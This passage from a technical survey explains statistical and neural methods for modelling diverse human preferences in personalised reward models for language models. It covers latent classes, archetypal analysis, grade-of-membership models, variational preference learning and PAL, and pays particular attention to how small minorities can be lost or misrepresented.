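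| Method | UltraFeedback: rankings assigned to the right class | Persona: comparisons assigned to the right class | UltraFeedback: pairs ordered correctly | Persona: pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | – | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Best Bradley–Terry mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Random assignment would put about 25% of UltraFeedback rankings and 8% of Persona comparisons in the right class. The Bradley–Terry mixtures were barely more accurate than that on UltraFeedback. On both datasets they predicted preferences less accurately than the best single model, so dividing people into the wrong groups can make predictions worse than not dividing them at all.

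The headline gains of 43.7% and 15.2% match percentage-point differences on UltraFeedback. MoPLEx assigned rankings to the right class 43.7 points more often than the best Bradley–Terry mixture, and ordered pairs correctly 15.2 points more often than the average of the five baselines. Using several classes contributed more to the improvement than switching to Plackett–Luce models. Using Bradley–Terry models in the same pipeline lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 71.6%, while using a single class lowered it to 65.5%.

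MoPLEx assigns a class to each ranking rather than to each person, so one annotator's rankings can end up in several classes. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the Bradley–Terry mixtures in the comparison, was designed to pool all of a person's choices before assigning a group, so its poor score at sorting single rankings doesn't show how well it would sort people who had each made many comparisons. Both datasets also had known groups built in, which real annotators may not have.

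### How many classes?

The researchers knew that the Persona test had 12 profiles. Accuracy was 65.2% with four classes, 69.6% with eight, 76.4% with 12 and 76.7% with 16. With fewer than 12 classes, different profiles had to share a model, and adding classes beyond 12 made little difference.

With real people, the right number of classes is unknown, and common ways of choosing it can leave out minorities. Analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit to the data and penalizes each extra parameter. They also look at class sizes. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* found that most tutorials advise against very small classes, with suggested minimums of 50 people or 5% of the sample. In a survey of 15,000 people, the 5% rule would exclude a class of 700.

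*Health Care Utilization Profiles in Young Ukrainian Refugee Children*, a study of 9,845 children, shows the rule in use. BIC was still improving at six and seven classes, but the researchers chose five, partly because the larger models included classes with under 5% of the children. They also noted that the improvement had slowed and that the five classes were more clearly separated.

Caution about small classes is reasonable, since one may reflect only noise from a few people. The same review warns of the "salsa effect", in which an analyst forces classes onto a population that has none. This could happen with a population like the one Zhang and colleagues surveyed in five countries, where they found a single broad peak. But if an analyst drops a small class, the model assigns its members to larger classes, whose profiles may not suit them. A better test of a small class is whether it reappears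 in a new sample.

Choosing the number of clusters by a score that rewards compactness can also hide differences that matter. Mohammadi and colleagues clustered 390 people who had labeled Spanish tweets and found that the silhouette score was higher for two clusters (0.465) than for three (0.349). But the two-cluster solution grouped people who called 7% of tweets sexist with people who called 89% sexist. One of the three features used for clustering measured how evenly a person's answers were split between yes and no, so someone who nearly always says no scores about the same on it as someone who nearly always says yes. The researchers used three clusters instead.

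The number of classes doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, start with many candidate profiles and alternate between moving them and adjusting their shares to fit the data. They prove that with enough candidates the fit approaches the best that any distribution of profiles within a chosen range could achieve. However, the method treats each answer as coming from a separately drawn profile. Its main guarantees concern how often the population as a whole will choose each option, so a good fit doesn't by itself establish which people form a minority.

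## Archetypes and grades of membership: people as blends of extreme types

With two clusters, k-means has to assign the person at 0.5 to one cluster or the other, while archetypal analysis can describe the same person as 57% short type and 43% long type. Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced the method in 1994. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces it to computer models of ozone that often took 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of real time. Researchers had time to simulate only a few days, so they needed to find days that could represent the rest.

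### Two sets of weights

Like k-means, archetypal analysis starts from a numerical profile xᵢ for each of n people, and the analyst chooses the number of archetypes, k. Each archetype is a blend of people:

pⱼ = bⱼ₁x₁ + bⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼₙxₙ

Each person is then approximately a blend of archetypes, with membership weights w. The w's for each person are nonnegative and sum to one, as are the b's for each archetype. The program searches for the b's and w's that minimize the total squared distance between people's profiles and their blends.

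The b's make each archetype a blend of real people, which keeps it inside the population's convex hull. Without them, the program could place three archetypes so far out that the triangle between them contained everybody. It would then fit any two-dimensional map of people perfectly, but we would learn little about them.

K-means minimizes the same total but requires each person to have one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the best archetypal fit is at least as close as the best k-means fit with the same k. For the ten people and k = 2, the total is 0 for archetypes and 0.077 for k-means.

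Finding both sets of weights at once is hard, but finding either is easy if the other stays fixed. Cutler and Breiman's program alternates:

1. Pick k people as the starting archetypes, often at random.
2. Keep the archetypes where they are and find each person's closest blend.
3. Keep the membership weights as they are and move each archetype, within the convex hull, to wherever it reduces the total most.
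4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

Suppose the program starts with archetypes at 0.2 and 0.5. No blend of these can reach the three people at 0.9. Their closest blend is 100% of the second archetype, which misses by 0.4. Four people now depend entirely on that archetype, so step 3 moves it to their average, 0.8. K-means can get stuck here, with centers at 0.2 and 0.8. In archetypal analysis, the person at 0.5 becomes an even blend of 0.2 and 0.8, so the second archetype can move closer to the other three people. It moves to 0.89 in the next round and then approaches 0.9. The total squared error falls from 0.48 to 0.12, 0.03 and 0.002, and then toward zero.

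As with k-means, analysts run the program from several starting points because a single run may settle on a poor solution. They usually choose k by adding archetypes until another one barely improves the fit.

### Why the archetypes are at the edge

With k = 1, the best archetype is the centroid. Cutler and Breiman proved that when k is greater than 1 but less than the number of people on the boundary of the convex hull, at least one best solution has every archetype on that boundary.

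Moving an archetype from inside the hull to its boundary never makes the fit worse. If archetype P is inside the hull, we can slide it directly away from another archetype, Q, until it reaches the boundary. P's old position is on the line between Q and the new P, so it is still a blend of the two, and all the other earlier blends remain available. Each person's closest blend is therefore at least as good as before. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (Bolós, Mollar-Gumbau and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to a wider family of methods.

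An archetype at the edge need not match any real person. In an example with 12 firms, Bolós and colleagues found an archetype that was 80% one firm and 20% another. If the sample contains no pure examples of a type, the archetype will be less extreme than the true type. A relaxed version of the method therefore lets archetypes lie slightly outside the hull of the data.

### Study hours: archetypes and cluster centers

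In *Biarchetype Analysis* (2023), Alcacer, Epifanio and Gual-Arnau analyzed how many hours a week 45 students at a Spanish university reported studying a subject at home over 17 weeks. Their method finds archetypes of students and weeks simultaneously, and they compared its results with those of a clustering model that also groups both together. The archetypal weeks correspond roughly to the start, middle and end of the semester.

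| Reference profile | Start (hours per week) | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetype: little work | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Archetype: late work | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Archetype: mid-semester work | 1.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Archetype: heavy work | 8.0 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Cluster center 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Cluster center 2 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Cluster center 3 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Cluster center 4 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

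The columns are only roughly comparable because the clustering model grouped weeks 4 and 8 with the last weeks of the semester. But the cluster centers differ mainly in how much students worked, while the archetypes also differ in when they worked. For example, the clustering model assigned two students who were 84% and 88% late type to cluster 2 with near certainty, and that cluster's center doesn't show that they crammed.

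The clustering summary missed the cramming because it gave only the cluster centers. Adding each student's deviation from their center would also have shown it. The archetypal summary lists the extremes but not how many students are near them, and in a sample of 45, a handful of students can be enough to produce an extreme.

Fuzzy k-means lets people belong partly to several clusters, but its cluster centers stay in the middle of the data rather than at the extremes. In one analysis of countries' wealth and healthy life expectancy with two clusters, two countries were equally far from the center of the less happy cluster, with memberships of 79% and 94%. Archetypal analysis described them as blends containing 43% and 13% of the happiest archetype, which makes the difference between them easier to see.

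### The grade of membership model

Survey answers are often just yes or no, and averaging two people's answers doesn't produce another possible set of answers. Woodbury, Clive and Garson proposed the grade of membership model in 1978, for medical data where a patient might fit several diagnoses in part. It blends probabilities instead. Each extreme profile is a list of probabilities, in which λₖⱼ is the chance that someone who belongs entirely to profile k says yes to question j. For everyone else:

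P(person i says yes to question j) = wᵢ₁λ₁ⱼ + wᵢ₂λ₂ⱼ + … + wᵢₖλₖⱼ

Given a person's weights, the model treats their answers as independent, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer. A probabilistic version of archetypal analysis, described in the survey by Alcacer and colleagues, also represents its archetypes as probabilities.

An equivalent description of the model is that, for each question, the person draws a profile at random, with chances equal to their membership weights, and answers as a full member of that profile would. Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard (2007), in *Describing Disability Through Individual-Level Mixture Models for Multivariate Binary Data*, use this description to fit the model and to prove that it is equivalent to a latent class model with many more, tightly constrained classes. Their program draws a likely profile for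 every answer, updates the profiles from the answers assigned to them, and updates each person's weights from the profiles drawn for that person's answers. It repeats these steps thousands of times, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are.

### Sixteen questions about disability

Erosheva and colleagues applied the model to a US survey of people aged 65 and over. Each record had 16 yes/no answers about difficulty with everyday activities, from eating and bathing to cooking and managing money. They pooled 21,574 records from four waves between 1982 and 1994, treating repeated records of the same person as independent.

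A single scale from healthy to disabled could not explain the answers. Among grade of membership models with different numbers of profiles, the one with nine best reproduced the counts of the most common answer patterns, though other criteria favored seven or ten.

The nine-profile model had trouble with the healthiest people. In 3,853 records, or 18% of the total, the person reported no difficulty at all, but the model predicted only 3,269. Two of its nine profiles were also practically identical healthy ones. The researchers therefore added a separate group of people who never report a difficulty, which they estimated at 15% of the population, and used eight profiles for everybody else. The new model fitted the other common patterns better as well. Five of its profiles show the range (the names are descriptive):

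| Chance of difficulty with | Mostly healthy | Heavy housework | Mobility | Household and mental tasks | Severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 74% |
| Getting around inside | 0% | 0% | 74% | 30% | 98% |
| Heavy housework | 10% | 94% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| Cooking | 0% | 1% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Managing money | 5% | 1% | 0% | 62% | 91% |

Someone who was half "mobility" and half "household and mental tasks" would have a 52% chance of difficulty getting around indoors, a 41% chance of difficulty cooking and a 31% chance of difficulty managing money.

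Few people were such even blends. The fitted distribution of weights implies that, outside the healthy group, about three-quarters of people would draw the same profile for all 16 questions. For them, the model works like a latent class model, and blending matters only for the remaining quarter. The study doesn't establish how much worse ordinary latent classes would have fitted, because Erosheva and colleagues used latent class estimates as starting values and compared the fit of grade of membership models only with one another. Their solution for the healthy group shows that blends and classes can work together, and that blends alone can fit a large group of identical people poorly.

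### Three meanings of a blend

Archetypal analysis blends positions, and the grade of membership model blends answer probabilities. A model can also blend reward functions. These three kinds of blending can lead to different predictions for the same weights.

A person might be half short type, with an ideal length of 0.2, and half long type, with an ideal length of 0.9, and have to choose between answers of length 0.2 and 0.55.

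If the model blends ideal points, the person's ideal is 0.55, so without noise they always pick the answer of length 0.55. If it blends probabilities, the person chooses like the short type half the time and like the long type the other half. Without noise, the short type always picks 0.2 and the long type always picks 0.55, so the person has a 50% chance of picking each. Adding the noise from the ten-person example brings the two predictions closer together. The chance of picking 0.55 is then 77% with blended ideal points and 60% with blended probabilities.

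Blending rewards gives the same result as blending ideal points if rewards depend on squared distance, as they do in the example:

½ × [−10(x − 0.2)²] + ½ × [−10(x − 0.9)²] = −10(x − 0.55)² − 1.225

The 1.225 is the same for every answer, so it affects neither the ranking nor the choice probabilities. Other kinds of reward may not give the blend a single peak at 0.55. If each type's reward falls in proportion to the distance from its ideal, the half-and-half person is indifferent between all lengths from 0.2 to 0.9. If each type's reward peaks sharply at its ideal and is close to zero elsewhere, the blended reward has two peaks, and the person prefers 0.2 to 0.55.

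A developer therefore needs to know what a model blends before acting on its weights. Suppose the half-and-half person can choose from lengths 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9. Without noise, a model that blends ideal points predicts that they always pick 0.55, while one that blends probabilities predicts that they never do. Medium-length answers would please this person if they like medium length, but not if they want brief answers to some questions and essays in reply to others. Among recent reward models for individual users, PAL blends ideal points and LoRe blends reward functions.

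### Minorities at the edge and inside the hull

Archetypal analysis seems well suited to keeping minorities visible because it looks for extremes instead of averages, and sometimes it does this very well. In the earlier population with 500 people at 0.1, another 500 at 0.3 and a minority at 0.9, k-means with two centers gave the minority its own center only if the minority had at least 30 members. Archetypal analysis with two archetypes places the archetypes at 0.1 and 0.9 even if the minority is one person.

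But the 500 people at 0.3 get no archetype, although they are about half the population. The method describes them as 75% short type and 25% long type. This fits them exactly, so a third archetype could not improve the fit, and the objective would not favor placing it at 0.3. The same is true of any group inside the hull of the archetypes, however large or distinct.

A summary that lists only the archetypes leaves these people out, and a developer who built one assistant for each archetype would have none suited to people at 0.3. The group is visible if the analyst keeps everyone's membership weights, since a chart of the weights would show 500 people at the same point. One remedy is to look for groups among the weights. The survey by Alcacer and colleagues mentions a method of this kind, which finds prototypes by combining archetypal analysis with statistical tools for shares that sum to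 one.

Even a group at the edge of the data may not get its own archetype. Suppose 100 people want very short, informal answers, another 100 want very long, informal ones, and ten want formal answers of medium length. On scales of length and formality from 0 to 1, the groups are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). With two archetypes, the best fit places them near the two large groups and describes each of the ten people as an equal blend of the two, with a formality of 0.04 instead of 1. The ten get their own archetype only if the analyst allows a third.

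Real preference profiles have many dimensions, and the number of points on the boundary of the hull can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most people may therefore be on the boundary. A few archetypes cannot represent them all, so group size and distance matter again, as they do in k-means.

Bolós and colleagues show with real data that groups in the middle can be left without a representative. They described 166 countries by their ranks on human rights, life expectancy, labor force participation and scientific articles per million people. They then looked for archetypoids, which are archetypes that must be actual members of the dataset. The first four-archetypoid solution consisted of Finland, Qatar, Djibouti and Niger. All four are in the highest or lowest of the United Nations' four development categories, so none came from the two middle categories, which contain 77 countries.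 With eight archetypoids, there was still none from the second-lowest category, which contains 39 countries.

Their remedy is to reserve archetypes for named groups. Reserving an equal number for each category raised the total squared error by 9% with four archetypoids and by 23% with eight. This is a modest increase in exchange for including everyone, but the analyst has to know in advance which groups to protect. A reserved representative can also be an extreme member of its group. With one place per category, Angola represented the second-lowest category, although it ranked last of the 166 countries for scientific articles.

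### Outliers, careless answers and noise

Archetypes are so sensitive to extreme values that a mistake in the data can create one, just as a single extreme person can. If someone records one of the 0.9s in the ten-person example as 9, the two archetypes move to 0.2 and 9, and the other two people at 0.9 become 92% short type. The fit is still perfect, so it doesn't reveal the error. A careless annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading can have a similar effect, because their choices look like those of an extreme long type.

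Analysts can use this to find outliers. The survey by Alcacer and colleagues includes an example with 11 points, ten along a line and one away from it. With three archetypes, the odd point stood out clearly in the membership weights. Of the methods compared, only searching those weights for isolated points detected it.

Ordinary noise also pushes archetypes outward. Suppose everyone in the ten-person example gives 20 answers, with normally distributed noise of the same size as in the shrinkage example. The lowest and highest estimated ideals would average about 0.02 and 1.02, although the true extremes are 0.2 and 0.9. A larger sample makes this worse because it is likely to include more extreme errors. With 1,000 people in the same proportions, the lowest and highest estimates would average about −0.24 and 1.31.

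This agrees with the theory. *Consistency of archetypal analysis* (2020) proves that archetypes converge as the sample grows if the data are bounded, but its proof for unbounded data requires a modified method. Shrinking people's estimates before looking for archetypes counteracts some of the outward push, but it also pulls people who really are extreme inward.

Robust versions of archetypal analysis change the penalty for a poor fit. Squared error penalizes a poor fit to one distant person very heavily. The Huber penalty grows more slowly beyond a chosen distance, and Tukey's biweight stops growing altogether, so the best solution may no longer place an archetype near one strange record. These penalties help only when moving an archetype toward the outlier makes the fit worse for other people. They would not rule out the archetypes at 0.2 and 9, which fit everybody exactly. They can also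 worsen the fit for a real minority. In the example with two archetypes, they would give less weight to the ten people who want formal answers.

An outlier can still become an archetypoid, but the analyst can then read that person's actual answers and look for a typing error or a run of identical clicks. If the answers look plausible, asking the same person again will help show whether the preference lasts.

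## Continuous latent preferences

A continuous latent model describes each person by their position on hidden dimensions, rather than using a few profiles as clusters and archetypes do. The idea comes from psychological testing, and researchers have recently built several reward models on it.

### Factor analysis and item response models

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It attributes the pattern to a few hidden dimensions, called factors, and models person i's answer to question j as

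xᵢⱼ = mⱼ + aⱼ₁zᵢ₁ + aⱼ₂zᵢ₂ + … + noise

Here mⱼ is the average answer to the question, and the z's are the person's positions on the factors. The a's are loadings, which measure how strongly answers to the question depend on each factor.

Suppose a survey asks how much people like long answers, formal answers and jokes. Responses to all three questions depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, and the factor and the responses each have a variance of 1. Someone with a factor score of z = 2 should be 1.6 standard deviations above average in liking long answers and 1 below average in liking jokes. The correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so length and formality should have a correlation of 0.48. An analyst sees only the correlations and estimates the loadings that best reproduce them. Matrix factorization of ratings, common in recommender systems,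 has a similar structure.

With two or more factors, the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. If people differ in how much length and formality they want, axes for "length plus formality" and "length minus formality" describe them just as well as separate axes for length and formality.

Item response theory deals with answers that are right or wrong. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), which credits it to Lord in 1952, describes it as inferring each test-taker's skill and each question's difficulty from the answers. A common version is

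P(person i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(zᵢ − bⱼ)))

The difficulty bⱼ is the skill level at which a person has an even chance of answering the question correctly, and aⱼ sets how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it.

In the ten-person example, the chance of picking the longer of two answers already follows the formula above, where z is the person's ideal length, b is the midpoint of the two lengths and a is 20 times the gap between them. For a choice between 0.3 and 0.6, b is 0.45 and a is 6. A choice between 0.2 and 0.7 has the same midpoint, but a is 10. With this wider gap, the six people at 0.2 would pick the shorter answer 92% of the time instead of 82%, and the three at 0.9 would pick it 1% of the time instead of 6%. Choosing questions well can therefore reduce the number needed to locate a person.

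### Variational preference learning

A test has a fixed list of questions, but an AI assistant's users compare responses that nobody has seen before. A reward model therefore has to work out from the text how a choice depends on z. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, did this with two neural networks, an encoder and a reward network. Variational preference learning (VPL) works as follows:

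1. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. The encoder reads a few of a person's past comparisons and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent dimension.
3. The program draws a position z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. The reward network takes z and the embedding of a new response and outputs a score.
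5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability.

Training adjusts both networks to maximize

average of log P(chosen over rejected, given z) − β × KL(q, p)

The first part rewards accurate predictions. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for the person, p is a prior distribution that is the same for everybody, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q is from p. The weight β sets how much this matters. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the KL term for each dimension is

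½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero only when μ is 0 and σ² is 1, which means that the encoder has learned nothing about the person.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In one dataset, two types of people agreed that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagreed about cats and dogs. On the disputed pairs, a single reward model predicted 63% of choices and VPL predicted all of them. In another dataset, built from UltraFeedback, one type chose the more helpful response and the other chose the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs where the two types disagreed, so a single model could do no better than 50%. VPL reached 75%. With four types, the single model scored 53% and VPL scored 61%.

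VPL still beat the single model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers that the encoder read. In simulated robot tasks, asking about the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions. But the language tests used two or four exact types, so they show that a continuous model can find hidden classes, not that it can place people who vary continuously.

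### What the prior does to unusual people

A prior centered on zero pulls everyone toward zero, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Suppose each of a person's n answers gives a noisy reading of z, with noise variance s, and the readings average z̄. The value of μ that maximizes the objective, summed over the n answers, is then

μ = z̄ / (1 + βs/n)

With β = 1, this is the shrinkage rule for a population with variance 1. If s is 4 and someone's answers average z = 3, which is very unusual, the estimate is 1 after two answers and 2.5 after 20.

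In practice, the pull toward the center can be much weaker. Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the pets dataset and to zero, which removes the pull entirely, for UltraFeedback. Removing the pull avoids making unusual people look more typical than they are, but it also removes shrinkage's protection against noise.

### Posterior collapse

The reward network can also learn to ignore z. Distinguishing between people then no longer improves its predictions, so the encoder learns to output the prior's mean and variance for everybody, which reduces the KL penalty to zero. Researchers call this posterior collapse. The model predicts the same rewards for everyone, even though it still produces a vector for each user.

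Collapse is more likely when each person gives few answers. When the ten people choose between lengths 0.3 and 0.6, knowing each person's ideal raises the average log-probability of an answer from −0.69 to −0.42, a gain of 0.26. Suppose the encoder's estimate of each person's position has a variance of 0.1, compared with 1 for the whole population. With β = 1, the KL penalty then averages 1.15 per person. Two answers per person gain at most 0.53, which is less than the penalty, but five gain up to 1.32. A less precise estimate would reduce both the penalty and the gain.

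*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that leaves each person's data on their own device. Each device has so few comparisons that the KL term dominates the objective.

Collapse also has causes other than the prior. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed it in VPL even with β as low as 0.0000003. They suggest that noisy choices between complex texts make it hard for the encoder to learn anything stable, and that the reward network can already predict many choices from the responses alone. Once the reward network ignores z, even a tiny penalty can push the encoder's output to the prior.

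### Swap-guided preference learning

To check whether an encoder was working, Kim and Kim reversed every choice in a person's comparisons, creating an imaginary person with the opposite preferences. In a healthy model, μ changed sign and the variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed model neither changed.

Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave like the healthy model. It adds this penalty, in which ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and cos measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction (1) or in opposite directions (−1):

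½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

The penalty is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. The weight η is 0.1.

SPL also passes z through a series of transformations that can bend the normal distribution into other shapes. These transformations use information that reverses under a swap only to shift z, and information that doesn't reverse only to stretch it. Finally, SPL lets z rescale the response's embedding, so that z can have more influence when it carries a clear signal.

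The table shows the share of choices predicted correctly with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Pets | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With two types, the single model scores 62.6%, well above the 50% limit in Poddar and colleagues' test, so the two studies' UltraFeedback scores aren't comparable.

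With four types, VPL collapsed at every β that Kim and Kim tried, and SPL never did. With two types, VPL avoided collapse at some settings, and about 90% of its latent dimensions varied between people, but it was hardly more accurate than the single model. Latent vectors therefore need to vary in ways that help predict people's choices.

The swap penalty's own contribution is less clear. With four types, removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5% for a smaller model, but only from 62.2% to 62.1% for the 8B model. SPL's advantage also shrank when people supplied only two to four comparisons each, with SPL predicting 58.1% of choices correctly and both the single model and VPL predicting 56.9%.

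If the mirror symmetry were exact, so that reversing z reversed every preference, a person at z = 0 would be indifferent between all responses, even where everybody agrees. SPL imposes the symmetry on the encoder but not directly on the reward network, which can still learn shared preferences.

### Variational reward factorization

VPL draws one z and scores responses as if that z were correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead carries the uncertainty about a person into the predicted choice. In variational reward factorization (VRF), the encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and combines these distributions, giving more weight to those with less variance. If one comparison gives a mean position of 0 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of 1 with variance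 4, the combined distribution has mean 0.2 and variance 0.8.

The model also learns a small set of shared bases. Each is a normal distribution in the same space, paired with its own reward function. A person's weight on a base depends on how close the two distributions are in both mean and spread, and the weights sum to one. For a pair of responses A and B, let Δₖ be the amount by which base k favors A. VRF calculates the weighted mean M and weighted variance S of these amounts, and predicts

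P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M / √(1 + πS/8)))

Suppose a person has equal weights on two bases, one favoring A by 3 points and the other favoring B by 1. M is 1 and S is 4, so the prediction is 65%. If both bases favored A by 1 point, S would be zero and the prediction would be 73%.

On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, VRF correctly predicted 95.3% of choices when preferences were most diverse, compared with 90.4% for a single reward model. On PRISM and a dataset of human judgments of summaries, its accuracy was higher by an average of about two points. Its probabilities were more reliable on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

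However, S measures how much a person's bases disagree, not how uncertain the estimate of their preferences is. Someone who has consistently preferred an even blend of two styles gets the same S as someone whose few comparisons leave it unclear which style they prefer. The spread of a person's distribution doesn't distinguish these cases either. In Lee and colleagues' examples, one person had a wide spread because they had made only three comparisons, and another because their ten comparisons covered five styles.

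VRF is also less flexible than VPL. It can place a person's z anywhere, but the reward is always a blend of the bases, so VRF cannot represent preferences outside the bases' convex hull.

### Decomposed reward models

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for preference dimensions without an encoder. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward function that scores a response by how far its embedding lies along that direction.

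To adapt to a new user, the method measures each direction's average prediction error Lₖ on a few of that user's comparisons, then weights the directions in proportion to e^(−Lₖ).

In one test, the "users" were five attributes, such as humor and scientific rigor, rather than people. With five comparisons per attribute and a 2-billion-parameter base model, accuracy rose from 71% for a single reward model to 90%. Random directions weighted the same way reached 85%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from.

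The method doesn't use data on who made each comparison, so its directions can't separate differences between people from differences between responses. The directions hardly depend on people's choices. Reversing a choice flips the sign of the difference between the two responses but doesn't change its contribution to the variation around zero, so choices affect the directions only if the analyst first subtracts the average difference. A direction can rank high because responses vary greatly in length, even if everybody wants the same length. A minority's concern that affects few of the compared responses may rank below the 100 directions used in the tests.

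The directions are also hard to name. For example, the same direction best predicted both humor and user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manually examine each direction and that some could capture harmful preferences.

### Real users and unnamed minorities

Real people have been harder to predict than simulated types. In *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), VPL correctly predicted 58% of choices on PRISM with both models tested, while a single fine-tuned reward model predicted 62% and 64%. The single model had more training data because it could also use data from people with too few comparisons for VPL. But Lee and colleagues also found that VPL did slightly worse than a single model on PRISM, at 59.2% against 60.1%.

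In a continuous model, a small group can occupy its own region of the latent space without the analyst deciding how many groups there are. If the ten people's positions are accurate, the three at 0.9 remain visible as a separate clump, but the model's output doesn't include a label for the clump or its size. Poddar et al. and Kim and Kim could see groups in their plots partly because they knew each simulated person's type and colored the points by type. With real people, an analyst has to search for clusters, and k-means can again merge a small group with a larger one. Distances in the latent space can also be misleading, since a small step in z may change preferences greatly in one region and hardly at all in another.

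Ryan and colleagues argue that a written description of a user is easier to interpret than a long list of numbers. Their method generates such descriptions from a person's comparisons. With the largest model, 56% of the descriptions strongly matched what the person had said they wanted, as judged by a language model. The figure was 46–47% for descriptions paired with a random person, so a readable description may contain little that is specific to the person.

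### Does a normal prior bring back the typical person?

A factor model uses a linear rule to convert z into preferences. It sets each person's profile to c + Az, where c is the center and A holds the loadings. If z has a normal prior, this is the mixed logit's center plus normally distributed deviations, with the deviations limited to a few dimensions.

A neural network can use a more flexible rule, so a normal prior can produce two large groups with few people between them. Suppose z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule assigns an ideal length of 0.2 when z is below 0.25, 0.5 when z is between 0.25 and 0.52, and 0.9 when z is above 0.52. About 60% of people then have an ideal of 0.2, 10% have 0.5 and 30% have 0.9, as in the ten-person example.

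But the center of this latent space is a member of the majority, with an ideal of 0.2, rather than the average person, whose ideal would be 0.44. Suppose someone at z = 1 has made few comparisons. If the prior pulls the estimate of z to 0.5, their estimated ideal drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If it pulls the estimate of z to 0.2, the model treats them as a member of the majority. So a flexible model can represent people far from any typical person when it has enough data, but with little data it may treat a minority member as a typical member of the majority.

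Changing the prior can help. Lee and colleagues use an equal mixture of VRF's bases as the prior. When they replaced it with a normal distribution centered on zero, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM and by 1.6 to 1.8 points on the other two datasets. Koo and colleagues build each person's prior from other people's distributions and learn to give more weight to compatible ones. Both methods replace a single center with several, so the estimate for a person with few comparisons can move toward similar people. If a minority is missing from the mixture, the model still pulls its members toward other people's preferences. Developers can check for this by giving the encoder only two or three comparisons from people whose preferences they know well and seeing whose preferences the model predicts.

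## Reward models that blend prototypes, and tests against the alternatives

Variational reward factorization belongs to a family of reward models that describe each person by membership weights over a few shared profiles. PAL and LoRe are simpler members with no encoder, so they fit each person's weights directly to that person's comparisons. Researchers have tested both several times against a single reward model and against variational preference learning (VPL), with conflicting results.

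### PAL: a shared map and a few prototypes

PAL starts with a language model that converts text into an embedding of D numbers. Chen and colleagues add a map f, usually a small neural network, that rearranges the embeddings so that distances match how people judge responses. They also learn K prototypes and, for each person, K membership weights. The map and prototypes are the same for everyone.

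PAL has two variants. In the first, called PAL-A, each prototype is an ideal point, and a person's own ideal point aᵢ is a blend of them:

aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

score = −(distance between f(x) and f(aᵢ))²

Here x is the embedding of a prompt and response together. In the second variant, PAL-B, each prototype is a function gₖ that converts a prompt q into a direction, and a response y scores highly if its mapped embedding points the same way as the person's blend of directions:

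score = f(y) · (wᵢ₁g₁(q) + … + wᵢₖgₖ(q))

A PAL-B prototype can therefore favor short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice. Multiplying out the formula gives a weighted sum of K scores, so PAL-B blends reward functions, while PAL-A blends ideal points. In PAL-A, the two kinds of blend predict the same choices if f is linear, as they did for squared distances on the length scale, but can differ if f is a neural network. This is because applying f to the midpoint between two prototypes may not give the midpoint between their outputs.

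The training loop resembles that of an ordinary reward model:

1. Start with a random map, random prototypes and random weights.
2. Pick a batch of comparisons and, for each one, blend the prototypes using the weights of the person who made it.
3. Score both responses and calculate a loss, which is high when the model favors the rejected response.
4. Adjust the map, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the loss, then take another batch.

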